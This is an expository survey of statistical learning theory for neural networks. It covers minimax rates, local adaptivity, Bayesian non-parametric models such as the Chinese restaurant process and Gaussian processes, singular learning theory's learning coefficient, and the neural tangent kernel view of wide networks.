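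Those logarithms are large at realistic sample sizes. With a million examples, φ in the pairing example is 0.0001, but log³n is about 2,600, so the bound is 0.26 times an unknown constant. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithmic factor is probably an artefact of the proof. The conditions also require an unusual network, which in the same example has about 300 hidden layers but only on the order of 1,400 nonzero parameters. The analyst does not need to know which inputs belong together, because the theorem allows the nonzero parameters to be anywhere in the network and relies on an idealised training procedure to find the best places for them.

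Some classical methods cannot exploit this structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one variable with smoothness b. Networks that satisfy the theorem's conditions have an error of order n^(−2b/(2b+1)), up to logarithmic factors. A wavelet series, which adds up fixed local waves and fits only their coefficients, cannot do better than n^(−2b/(2b+d)). With b = 2 and 20 inputs, halving the error takes 2.4 times the data for the network and 64 times for the wavelets. A statistician who knew the form of the target could avoid the problem by fitting a function of the sum directly, but the network achieves its rate without anyone having to specify that form.

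Similar results hold for classification. In the doctoral dissertation *Nonparametric Perspective of Deep Learning*, Hu assumes that the best possible classifier can be written in terms of ReLU networks. Under this assumption, the optimal rate is n^(−2/3) for any number of inputs, and network classifiers achieve it.

Schmidt-Hieber finds it conceivable that many of the problems on which networks do well have this structure, a hidden hierarchy of simple steps. His theorem assumes such a hierarchy, so it can explain good results on a task that has one, but it doesn't show that any given task has one.

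### Targets that are smooth in some places and rough in others

So far the smoothness b has been the same everywhere. But many signals are flat over long stretches and change abruptly elsewhere. A method that adjusts to these differences is called locally adaptive.

Linear smoothers are not locally adaptive, meaning they cannot smooth less in a region where the outputs turn out to be jagged. This is because their prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Examples include nearest-neighbour prediction with a fixed k and kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are).

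Wang and Zhang's talk slides, *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, illustrate this with 1,000 noisy observations of a wave that oscillates faster and faster towards one end. With 50 degrees of freedom (a measure of effective complexity), a smoothing spline, which is a linear smoother, follows three cycles of the wave, while trend filtering, a locally adaptive method, follows about four. With 90 degrees of freedom, the spline also follows the fourth cycle but becomes jagged where the wave is slow.

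The limitation also appears in the rates. Suppose there is one input and the target's m-th derivative has bounded total variation, meaning that the derivative's rises and falls add up to a finite amount. The best possible rate is n^(−(2m+2)/(2m+3)), while no linear smoother can do better than n^(−(2m+1)/(2m+2)). For m = 0, which allows sudden jumps, halving the error takes 2.8 times the data with the best method and four times with the best linear smoother. For m = 2, the figures are nearly equal, at 2.24 and 2.30.

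Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, showed that networks can be locally adaptive under weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. They studied a parallel network, which sums the outputs of many narrow subnetworks.

Their explanation uses the scaling symmetry of ReLU units. Consider a chain of L weights, one per layer, whose product a sets the size of a subnetwork's contribution. Many combinations of weights have the same product, and their sum of squares is smallest, at L·|a|^(2/L), when all the weights have equal magnitude. Weight decay therefore acts as a penalty on |a|^(2/L). With two layers, the penalty for one contribution of size 1 is the same as for two of size 0.5. With four layers, the penalty for the two smaller contributions is 1.41 times as large, and with ten layers 1.74 times. In deep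 parallel networks, weight decay thus favours a few large contributions and pushes the other subnetworks towards zero. Each subnetwork can also adjust its shape to the data, so the whole network works like a spline with learned pieces.

Zhang and Wang prove that the error of the best weight-decayed network approaches the minimax rate as the depth grows, however many surplus subnetworks there are. The analyst has to tune only the strength of the weight decay. The proof requires targets smooth enough to exclude jumps, and in one dimension, read strictly, it requires m to be at least 2. The guaranteed exponent for a network of depth L is

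−(2m+2)(1 − 2/L)/(2m + 3 − 2/L).

For m = 2, this beats the limit for linear smoothers only if the network has more than 62 layers. There is also an error that shrinks exponentially with depth. The theorem separates networks from kernel methods in principle, but for one input the guaranteed gain is tiny.

Zhang and Wang's experiments are more encouraging. On two test functions, each with smooth and rough parts, the parallel network performed about as well as trend filtering and wavelets, and had lower error than a much more complex smoothing spline. After training, most of the network's subnetworks produced a constant. An ordinary fully connected network behaved more like the smoothing spline and did not seem to be locally adaptive. The advantage may therefore depend on the parallel architecture, and Zhang and Wang leave open whether their theorem extends to ordinary or convolutional networks.

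In the slides, Wang and Zhang conjecture more broadly that networks are no better than the best classical method on any specific problem, but can match it on each problem without careful specification. The experiments fit this conjecture, since trend filtering had a slightly lower best error than the parallel network on both functions.

### Reading scaling exponents as rates

As the number of training examples n grows, a network's error on new data often falls roughly as a power of n. The exponent is the slope of the line when error is plotted against n on logarithmic axes. If networks are non-parametric estimators, one might try to estimate the dimension of the data by setting this exponent equal to the minimax exponent and solving for the dimension.

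If the squared error falls as n^(−a), the formula gives

d/b = 2(1 − a)/a.

A measured exponent of 0.1 implies that d/b, the ratio of dimension to smoothness, is 18. The dimension is then 18 if the target has smoothness 1, 36 if the smoothness is 2, and 90 if it is 5. The exponent determines only the ratio, so testing the theory requires an independent estimate of the smoothness or the dimension.

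The relevant dimension may also be much lower than the number of inputs. A thousand-pixel picture of an object on a turntable has a thousand inputs, but if only the angle changes, all the pictures lie on a one-dimensional curve. *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks* (Yan, Chen and Yao, 2025) lists several studies in which network estimators adapt to inputs with low intrinsic dimension. For a compositional target, the relevant dimension is the number of variables each step uses, which could be small even if the inputs fill a high-dimensional space. We cannot infer from a favourable exponent which of these explanations is correct.

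Unavoidable error can distort the estimate too. Suppose the measured loss is 1 + n^(−0.5), where the 1 comes from noise in the outputs that no predictor could remove. Between 100 and 10,000 examples, the loss falls from 1.1 to 1.01. Fitting a power law to these two values without subtracting the 1 would give an exponent of 0.019 instead of 0.5 and, with b = 2, an estimated dimension of 212 instead of 4.

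Even a correct exponent has to be compared with the right theory. The minimax formula applies to noisy outputs. If the outputs have no noise, error comes only from the gaps between examples, and local methods can achieve n^(−2b/d), so an exponent of 0.1 with b = 2 would imply 40 dimensions instead of 36. The formula also describes the error on the worst-case target, while an experiment measures the error on one task. A single power law is weak support for the non-parametric reading, since many assumptions about the target and the learner lead to one. It would be good support if the exponent matched the dimension across many data sets of known dimension.

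### The ideal minimiser and the trained network

The main objection to this theory is that most of its theorems concern a network that nobody knows how to find. That network has the smallest, or nearly the smallest, training loss within a carefully chosen family, and gradient descent may not find it. Geman and colleagues acknowledged that their consistency argument applied to the true minimiser, not to the output of backpropagation. Yan and colleagues make the same criticism of most of the later literature, and add that its limits on network size do not match the practice of using far more parameters than examples.

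Schmidt-Hieber's theorem accounts for imperfect training through a term Δ, the expected gap between the training error that a method achieves and the lowest training error in the family. If Δ is small compared with the rate, the network predicts well. If Δ is larger, upper and lower bounds show that the prediction error is of the same order as Δ. He mentions a heuristic argument from the physics of disordered magnets that most local minima are nearly as good as the global one. Even a proof of this would leave part of the gap between the theorem and practice, because ordinary gradient descent does not search among networks with a prescribed number of nonzero weights.

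Departing from the minimiser can also be useful. In the experiments with handwritten digits, networks predicted better when training stopped well before it converged. This is compatible with Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, in which the limit on nonzero parameters controls the variance. Without such a limit, the path that training takes can partly control the variance, and a theory of the minimiser doesn't cover this effect.

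Yan and colleagues respond to the objection by analysing the network that training produces. Their networks are much wider than the number of examples and start from random, normally distributed weights. They train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a loss that includes a penalty on the weights. They prove that, with high probability over the starting weights, the network stays close to the path of a kernel method throughout training. The method uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at each. They use this result to prove that training converges and to bound the trained network's error.

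Networks can also be used in models that are partly parametric, such as y = βz + f(x) + noise, where β might be the effect of a treatment and a network estimates the unknown function f. The error in the estimate of β can still shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, as in an ordinary parametric model, even though f takes more data to learn. The proof of this rate requires that small changes to the trained weights can alter the network's function in enough different directions. This condition can fail if, for example, all the weights within each layer are equal, because many of the parameters then have the same effect and the number of independent directions grows only with the depth. Random starting weights make such a case unlikely, but an analysis of the ideal minimiser could not use this fact because it ignores training.

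Under this approach, the trained network has the same limits as its kernel. Yan and colleagues show that the kernel's function space consists of functions with (d + 1)/2 square-integrable derivatives, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that means a smoothness of 10.5. The minimax formula then gives an exponent of −0.51, so halving the error takes only 3.9 times the data, but few people would expect a practical target to be so smooth. With squared loss, a fixed kernel also makes the method a linear smoother, so it cannot be locally adaptive. This theorem about trained networks therefore covers a regime in which they behave like a classical method, whereas the theorems in which networks outperform classical methods assume an ideal minimiser.

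## Bayesian non-parametric models and how their complexity grows with data

With a sieve, the analyst switches to a bigger network as more data arrive. A Bayesian non-parametric approach instead uses a single model with no upper limit on its size, and fitting that model includes inferring from the data how much of it to use.

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which gives each possible explanation a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that explanation, and rescales the products to sum to 1, giving the posterior. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) contrasts this approach with the usual practice of fitting several models of different sizes and choosing one with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. A Bayesian non-parametric model instead treats size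 as another unknown with its own posterior.

### Clusters without a fixed number

In a mixture model, every data point comes from one of several clusters, and each cluster has its own distribution, such as a bell curve around its own mean. An ordinary mixture model needs the number of clusters in advance. The Chinese restaurant process is a prior over groupings that does without it. Customers (the data points) enter a restaurant one at a time and sit at tables (the clusters). The n-th customer joins a table that already has m people with probability

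m / (n − 1 + α),

and starts a new table with probability α / (n − 1 + α). The number α is the concentration parameter, and larger values produce more tables.

Take α = 1. The second customer joins the first with probability 1/2, and if so the third joins them with probability 2/3. All three therefore share a table with probability 1/3. They sit at three separate tables with probability 1/6, and each of the three ways to seat two together and one apart also has probability 1/6. The order of arrival makes no difference. In general, a grouping of N points into K clusters of sizes N₁, …, N_K has probability

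α^K · (N₁ − 1)! ⋯ (N_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1) ⋯ (α + N − 1)],

which depends only on the sizes.

The expected number of tables is the sum of every customer's chance of starting a new one. With α = 1, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or about 5.2 for 100 points and 9.8 for 10,000. Gershman and Blei's approximation, α log N, gives 4.6 and 9.2. The dataset must grow about 2.7-fold for each additional expected cluster, so the expected number of clusters grows without limit, but very slowly.

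These figures describe the prior, and the data can change them greatly. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) uses normally distributed clusters with variance 1 and a standard normal prior on their means. With only two data points and α = 1, the prior probability that they belong to the same cluster is 1/2. The posterior probability rises to 84% if both points are at 3, and falls to 1.3% if one is at 3 and the other at −3.

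The Dirichlet process supplies the proportions behind these groupings. One way to construct them is to break a random fraction off a stick of length 1, then a random fraction off what remains, and so on forever. The lengths of the pieces are the shares of infinitely many clusters. With α = 1, they average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the first ten clusters hold 99.9% of the total on average. Drawing data points according to these shares produces groupings with exactly the same probabilities as the Chinese restaurant process. A mixture model built this way is called a Dirichlet process mixture.

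Any realistic data set has too many possible groupings to list, so the usual method is a form of random sampling. Gibbs sampling removes one point at a time and reassigns it to a cluster at random. The chance of choosing each cluster is proportional to its probability under the restaurant rule multiplied by how well the point fits it. Every point can be treated as the last customer because the order doesn't matter. Gershman and Blei applied this method to response times from a decision-making experiment. They found clusters for the two main peaks in the data and for a small group of unusually fast responses.

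The Indian buffet process is a prior for objects that belong to several groups at once. Each customer (object) takes several dishes (features) instead of choosing one table. The i-th customer takes a dish that m earlier customers took with probability m/i, and then takes a random number of new dishes, α/i on average. The expected number of dishes overall is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which grows at the same slow rate as the number of tables. *A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes* (2012) derives the process by taking a model with K features and letting K go to infinity. Gershman and Blei used the process to estimate how many abilities underlie the scores of 234 people on 13 reasoning tasks, and the posterior favoured between four and seven.

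### When the posterior gets the number wrong

Miller and Harrison proved that the posterior number of clusters can be a very poor estimate of how many groups really exist. In their example, all the data come from a single standard normal distribution, so the right answer is one cluster, but the posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

The prior causes this. With α = 1, there are N ways to give one point its own cluster, and each is about 1/N as probable as a single cluster that holds everything, so together they are about as probable as the single cluster. The ways to split off two points are together about half as probable as the single cluster, the ways to split off three are about a third as probable, and the total grows without limit as N increases. The likelihood barely counteracts this, because a tiny extra cluster hardly affects the fit.

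The error does little harm to prediction because the surplus clusters have a vanishing share of the data, and the estimated density still converges to the true one. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reported small extra clusters in simulations with 10,000 points. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) extended the inconsistency proof to a related prior under which the number of clusters can grow faster, as a power of N.

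Miller and Harrison's remedy is to put a prior directly on the number of clusters. This recovers the right number if the clusters have the assumed shape, but real clusters rarely do. According to *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), when the assumed shape is wrong, the posterior number of clusters grows without limit as data accumulate, even with this remedy. A lopsided cluster, for example, needs more and more bell curves to match its outline as the data reveal it in finer detail. It is therefore safer to read the posterior on complexity as an estimate of how many components a good description needs than as a count of real clusters.

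### Gaussian processes

For regression, the unknown is a function, and the prior has to cover functions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It needs a mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

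The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs become nearly independent, so a larger ℓ gives functions that vary more slowly.

Suppose we have n training outputs y, each with independent noise of variance s². Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, and k* the list of kernel values between a new input x* and the training inputs. The posterior at x* is then Gaussian, with

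mean = k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k*.

With one observation of y = 1 at x = 0, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the prediction at x = 0 has mean 0.91 and variance 0.09. At x = 1, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.67, down from 1 before the observation. Farther away, the prediction approaches the prior.

The weights that the mean gives to the training outputs depend only on the inputs, so a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel is a linear smoother and can't be locally adaptive. (An infinitely wide network with random weights is also a Gaussian process, which is one starting point for the view that networks are kernel methods.)

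The length scale still needs a value. The standard way to choose it is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outputs averaged over all the functions in the prior. Its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term measures fit. The second penalizes complexity, because the determinant is larger when the prior allows the outputs to vary more freely. The third is constant for a given data set. The table shows the first two terms for two observations, at x = 0 and x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.1.

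| Outputs | Length scale | Fit term | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | −0.49 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.3 | −0.91 | −0.10 | −1.00 |
| 1 and −1 | 3 | −6.49 | 0.58 | −5.91 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.3 | −0.91 | −0.10 | −1.01 |

The data are three times as probable under the long length scale when the outputs agree, but 135 times as probable under the short one when the outputs have opposite signs. The short length scale can fit either result, but it spreads its probability over so many possible outcomes that none gets much. This complexity penalty follows from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, so nobody has to set its strength by hand.

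A Gaussian process is memory-based, like nearest neighbours, because every training point stays in the prediction formula. A common measure of its effective complexity is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + s²) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of K, in which a direction counts almost fully when λᵢ is much larger than the noise variance s² and hardly at all when it is much smaller. The two observations give 1.8 effective parameters with the short length scale and 1.3 with the long one. With 100 observations at each of the two inputs and the same kernel, the figure for the long length scale rises to 1.98, because the extra data reveal a difference between the function's values at the two inputs that the noise had hidden.

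The main drawback is that solving the equations exactly takes on the order of n³ operations, so ten times the data requires a thousand times the computation. For a million examples, K has a trillion entries. Approximations that summarise the data with a smaller set of representative points need much less computation, but they limit how complex the fit can become.

### The effective complexity of a fixed network

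The effective complexity of a fixed-size network can also grow with the data, and the marginal likelihood offers a way to measure it. Put a prior on the weights and define the free energy as minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so that a lower free energy means the model predicted the data better. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the free energy as the sum of two parts, the average training loss under the posterior and the distance of the posterior from the prior. (Here the loss is minus the log probability of the outputs, totalled over the examples.)

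For a well-behaved identifiable model with d parameters, the free energy is about

nL + (d/2) log n,

where L is the lowest average loss per example. The data pin each parameter down to a range of width about 1/√n. The weights that remain plausible then fill a fraction of about n^(−d/2) of the prior, and minus the logarithm of this fraction is the penalty. Every parameter costs the same.

This calculation fails for neural networks because they are not identifiable. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient, usually written λ but here c. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^c, ignoring logarithmic factors, as ε approaches zero. A small c means that many settings of the weights do nearly as well as the best.

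Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example that corresponds to a very small network, v·ReLU(wx). If the true output is always zero and the inputs are symmetric about zero, the loss is proportional to v²w². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the optimal weights form a cross instead of a single point. With both weights between −1 and 1, v²w² is below 0.0001 for 5.6% of the settings. In an identifiable model with loss v² + w², the loss is below 0.0001 for 0.008% of them. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for the network and 1 for the identifiable model, although both have two parameters.

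Watanabe's theorem states that the free energy is

nS + c log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where S is the average loss of the true distribution on the sample and m is a whole number that accounts for the logarithms in the volume. The learning coefficient is never more than d/2. It also controls accuracy on new data, because the expected error of the Bayesian prediction, measured as a divergence from the true distribution, is about c/n. With 10,000 examples, an identifiable model with 1,000 parameters has an expected error of 0.05, while a network with the same number of parameters and c = 50 has an expected error of 0.005.

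The theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, that the prior is positive on a bounded set of weights, and that the loss is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. It also assumes a mild condition on variance. ReLU networks can violate the analyticity condition at their kinks.

Each unit in the 12-unit ReLU network has a free scale, so the curve depends on only 25 independent parameters rather than all 37. If the target needs all twelve kinks, the learning coefficient c is therefore 12.5 (half of 25) instead of 18.5 (half of 37), and it is lower for simpler targets. This makes 2c an effective number of parameters, which equals the actual number, d, in an identifiable model.

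The posterior may converge to a single function without converging to a single set of weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more units than the target needs. Two units can split the output of one true unit in any proportion, and every split gives the same function and the same weight penalty, so the splits remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Similarly, in Dirichlet process mixtures, the density converges but the number of clusters does not.

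### How the posterior moves to more complex solutions

The same calculation applies to separate regions of a single network's weights. For a region with lowest loss L and learning coefficient c, the free energy is about

nL + c log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has most of the posterior probability. Because n grows faster than log n, a more complex solution with a slightly lower loss has higher free energy than a simple one when n is small, but lower free energy when n is large. The table compares a simple solution with a more accurate one that is ten times as complex.

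| Examples, n | Free energy, L = 0.10 and c = 5 | Free energy, L = 0.09 and c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 435 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 |

The two cross near n = 48,600, and the change is abrupt. A thousand examples before the crossing, the simple solution is more than 8,000 times as probable as the complex one, and a thousand examples after it the ratio is reversed. If the network also had a solution with L = 0.08 and c = 500, that solution would become the most probable at about 600,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) describes the related case in which solutions have equal loss and the posterior favours the one with the smallest learning coefficient.

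The formula leaves out constants that depend on the prior and on the shape of each region. A difference of 10 between the constants would move the crossing in the table by about 1,100 examples. The formula is also a large-sample result, so any crossing it predicts at a particular finite n needs to be checked by experiment.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) does this for a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. In its good solutions, the inputs' directions form regular polygons in a plane. The pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.069 and a learning coefficient of 7. The hexagon includes all six and has a lower loss, 0.048, but a higher coefficient, 8.5. The difference of 1.5 is half the number of parameters that are free in the pentagon but fixed in the hexagon. The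 theory predicted that the posterior would move from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and posterior samples showed the move between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest sample sizes, though only for a tiny network whose solutions people can classify by hand.

The table compares how complexity grows in the different models. For the Gaussian process, the kernel is the smaller of x and x′, which gives the jagged paths of a random walk. The inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the noise has variance 1.

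| Model | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant process, α = 1: expected clusters | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Random-walk Gaussian process: effective parameters | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| ReLU network with 12 units: effective parameters | at most 25 | at most 25 | at most 25 |

The Bayesian non-parametric models keep growing in complexity as data are added, at a rate that the prior largely determines. The network's complexity can grow only up to a limit, after which more data just refine the solution. This limit matters in a network with 12 units, but with billions of parameters it may be so high that the data never reach it, in which case the network's fixed size makes little practical difference.

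### From the posterior to gradient descent

All of this concerns the Bayesian posterior, which is a distribution over all settings of the network's weights. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random start, and nobody has proved that it selects solutions in the same way. The posterior shifts between solutions as examples are added, while gradient descent moves between them during training on a fixed set of examples.

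Chen and colleagues nevertheless found a similarity between training and the posterior in their small network. The training loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the level stretches matched polygon solutions that also appear in the posterior. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop. They proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which holds that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some sample size.

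Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficient by running a noisy version of gradient descent around the current weights and measuring how far the loss rose on average. In the version Levine describes, the noise is just strong enough that the total loss exceeds its minimum by about c log n, where c is the coefficient and n is the number of examples. An average excess of 92 with 10,000 examples would mean a coefficient of about 10. The estimates are rough. For the most degenerate solutions they were sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, and Chen and colleagues trusted the ranking of the estimates more than their values.

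Chen and colleagues note that jumps in the posterior and jumps during training need not be related. They never saw gradient descent move from pentagon to hexagon, although the posterior does. Gradient descent may be unable to reach a region that holds most of the posterior probability, for example if high-loss weights surround it. They also started many runs close to a high-loss solution to see more jumps, so the runs are not representative of ordinary training. For two of the jumps they observed in training, they could not determine whether the posterior makes the same jump.

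Later work has not settled how the theory relates to training by stochastic gradient descent. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models long training runs as diffusion through a porous landscape, whose structure depends on the learning coefficient, and reports experiments that support the model. But *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in stochastic gradient descent. Levine lists the connection as an open problem, even for networks without activation functions, where the equations of training have exact solutions. One obstacle is that the usual definition of a local learning coefficient applies only at a minimum, while training tends to pause at saddle points, where the loss can still fall in some direction.

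The theory explains precisely how the complexity of a model with a fixed number of parameters can depend on its data. The hypothesis that it also explains trained networks is well motivated, but its support still comes mostly from small examples.

### An alternative to deep learning

Some researchers see Bayesian non-parametrics as a competitor to deep networks. Moraffah (2024) argues in *Bayesian Nonparametrics* that a network's designer must fix its size before training and tune it by trial and error, while a Bayesian non-parametric model infers the right complexity from the data. He adds that these models quantify their uncertainty, which matters in medicine or autonomous driving, and that they work better on small data sets because the prior can include expert knowledge. He bases his argument on the models' general properties rather than on head-to-head tests.

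The argument about complexity is strongest when there are few data and the structure is simple. Choosing a length scale by marginal likelihood requires no trial and error and uses all the data for training. However, the contrast with networks is weaker than it looks, because a network that is too large can still produce a simple fit.

Bayesian non-parametric models also have settings that the analyst must choose. In the Chinese restaurant process, changing α from 1 to 10 raises the expected number of clusters for 100 points from 5.2 to 24.4. The analyst can infer α from the data, but still has to choose a prior for it and the shape of the clusters. In a Gaussian process, the kernel largely determines how the model generalizes, and the analyst can use the marginal likelihood to compare only the kernels they thought to try.

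The stated uncertainty depends on the same choices. The formula for a Gaussian process's posterior variance doesn't contain the training outputs, so with a fixed kernel the variance is the same whether two neighbouring outputs are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1. The outputs affect the variance only if they are used to choose the kernel. The error bars are reliable if the prior suits the problem, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

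Moraffah's claim that deep networks typically give only point estimates is also too strong. A network classifier normally outputs a probability for every category, though these probabilities can be poorly calibrated. People also train several networks from different random starts and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Rügamer finds that such an ensemble has the same form as the true posterior in one idealised case, with one hidden layer, no surplus units and unlimited data.

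Computation is a more serious problem for the Bayesian models. Moraffah describes their inference algorithms as efficient enough for large data sets, but the computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. Gershman and Blei note that samplers need many iterations and that it is hard to tell when they have run long enough. Variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, is faster but generally doesn't recover the true posterior. Large Bayesian neural networks have the same difficulty, since their posteriors are too complicated to compute exactly.

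For images and text, the main obstacle is representation. Like nearest-neighbour prediction, a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the Euclidean distance between images doesn't account for how their pixels are arranged, however much complexity the posterior allows. People can design better kernels for a particular kind of data, but a network can learn useful features during training. Moraffah credits deep networks with powerful representation learning and proposes hybrids of the two approaches. In deep kernel learning, one such hybrid, a network transforms the inputs before a Gaussian process compares them.

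## The view that trained networks are kernel methods

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with every training input. Some researchers argue that trained neural networks do the same, and that their weights store the examples compactly. This is a theorem for certain infinitely wide networks. A similar-looking formula exists for networks of ordinary size, but people disagree about how much it means.

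A kernel machine is a model of the form

f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. The kernel K must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which amounts to saying that it could be the covariance of a Gaussian process. The coefficients a₁ to aₙ and the constant b depend on the training data but are the same for every new input x. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process has this form, with the entries of (K + s²I)⁻¹y as its coefficients.

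### Wide networks with random weights

Take a network with one input and one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and scale its output by 1/√m:

f(x) = (1/√m)·[v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + vₘ·ReLU(wₘx + bₘ)].

If we draw every v, w and b independently from a standard normal distribution, each draw gives a different function, so the random weights define a prior over functions. Radford Neal worked out in his 1995 doctoral thesis what happens to this prior as the network gets wider.

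At a fixed input x, the sum in brackets has m independent terms with the same distribution. Each term has mean zero, because v is as likely to be negative as positive, and variance (x² + 1)/2. Dividing by √m gives the output this same variance at every width. By the central limit theorem, the output approaches a normal distribution as m grows. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution, is 15/m, or 1.25 for 12 units and 0.015 for 1,000.

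The same argument works for several inputs at once, using the central limit theorem for lists of numbers. The outputs become jointly Gaussian, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the average product of one unit's outputs at the two inputs:

k(x, x′) = average of ReLU(wx + b)·ReLU(wx′ + b).

For ReLU units this average has an exact formula. The outputs at 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.76, and those at −1 and 1 have a correlation of 0.32. So even before training, the network tends to give similar outputs to nearby inputs.

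In a deep network, if we hold one layer's outputs fixed, the inputs to the next layer's units are exactly Gaussian, because they are sums of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers. Their covariance is an average over the units of the earlier layer, and in a very wide layer this average hardly varies from one random draw of the weights to the next. We can therefore calculate each layer's kernel from the previous layer's kernel. Adding a second hidden layer without biases raises the correlation between the outputs at 0 and 1 from 0.76 to 0.79. Later proofs cover deep fully connected networks, convolutional networks with many channels, recurrent networks, and transformers with many attention heads.

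In Neal's limit, Bayesian inference for a very wide network becomes ordinary Gaussian process inference. But people usually train networks by gradient descent, which requires a different argument.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 to describe gradient descent in very wide networks. Let w now stand for all the parameters together, and let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to each parameter. With squared loss, ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and infinitely small steps, the parameters change at the rate

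dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ).

The output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K_t(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

If the output at a training input is too low, training raises it, and the output at x rises too if K_t is positive. This equation holds for a network of any size. It is hard to solve because the gradients, and therefore K_t, change as the weights change.

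Close to the starting weights w₀, the network is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀).

The approximation is linear in the parameters, although it can still curve as x changes. Its gradients are constant, so the kernel keeps its starting value K. The errors on the training set then follow dr/dt = −Kr, where r is the list of errors, and they decay exponentially to zero if K is invertible. At the end of training,

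f(x) = f₀(x) + k*ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀).

Here k* is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and the f₀ in brackets is the vector of initial outputs at those inputs. f₀ averages to zero over random initializations, which leaves k*ᵀK⁻¹y. This is the prediction of kernel regression with a fixed kernel, and also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noise-free observations.

In the one-layer ReLU network, the tangent kernel has two parts. The slopes for the output weights contribute exactly Neal's kernel, and the slopes for the hidden weights and biases contribute the rest. For the inputs 0 and 1, the two parts are 0.53 and 0.38. If the training data are y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1, solving two equations gives the coefficients −0.77 and 0.85. The average prediction of infinitely many trained networks, each infinitely wide, is then 0.49 at x = 0.5, close to the straight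 line between the points.

The result depends on the factor 1/√m. A network with linear units shows why, because it is simple enough to solve exactly. Let

f(x) = (1/√m)·(v₁w₁ + … + vₘwₘ)·x,

with one training example, y = 1 at x = 1. Suppose the output starts at zero and the average of v² + w² over the units starts at 2, its expected value for standard normal weights. The tangent kernel at x = 1 is then 2√(1 + f²/m) throughout training, where f is the current output. If we replace 1/√m with 1/m, it is (2/m)√(1 + f²) instead.

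| Units, m | Growth of the kernel with factor 1/√m | Growth of the kernel with factor 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 41% |

With 1/√m scaling, each weight needs to move only by about 1/√m to fit the example, because m small changes add up. With 1/m scaling, the required movement per weight stays about the same as m grows. A fixed kernel therefore requires a suitable scale for the weights and the learning rate, as well as great width.

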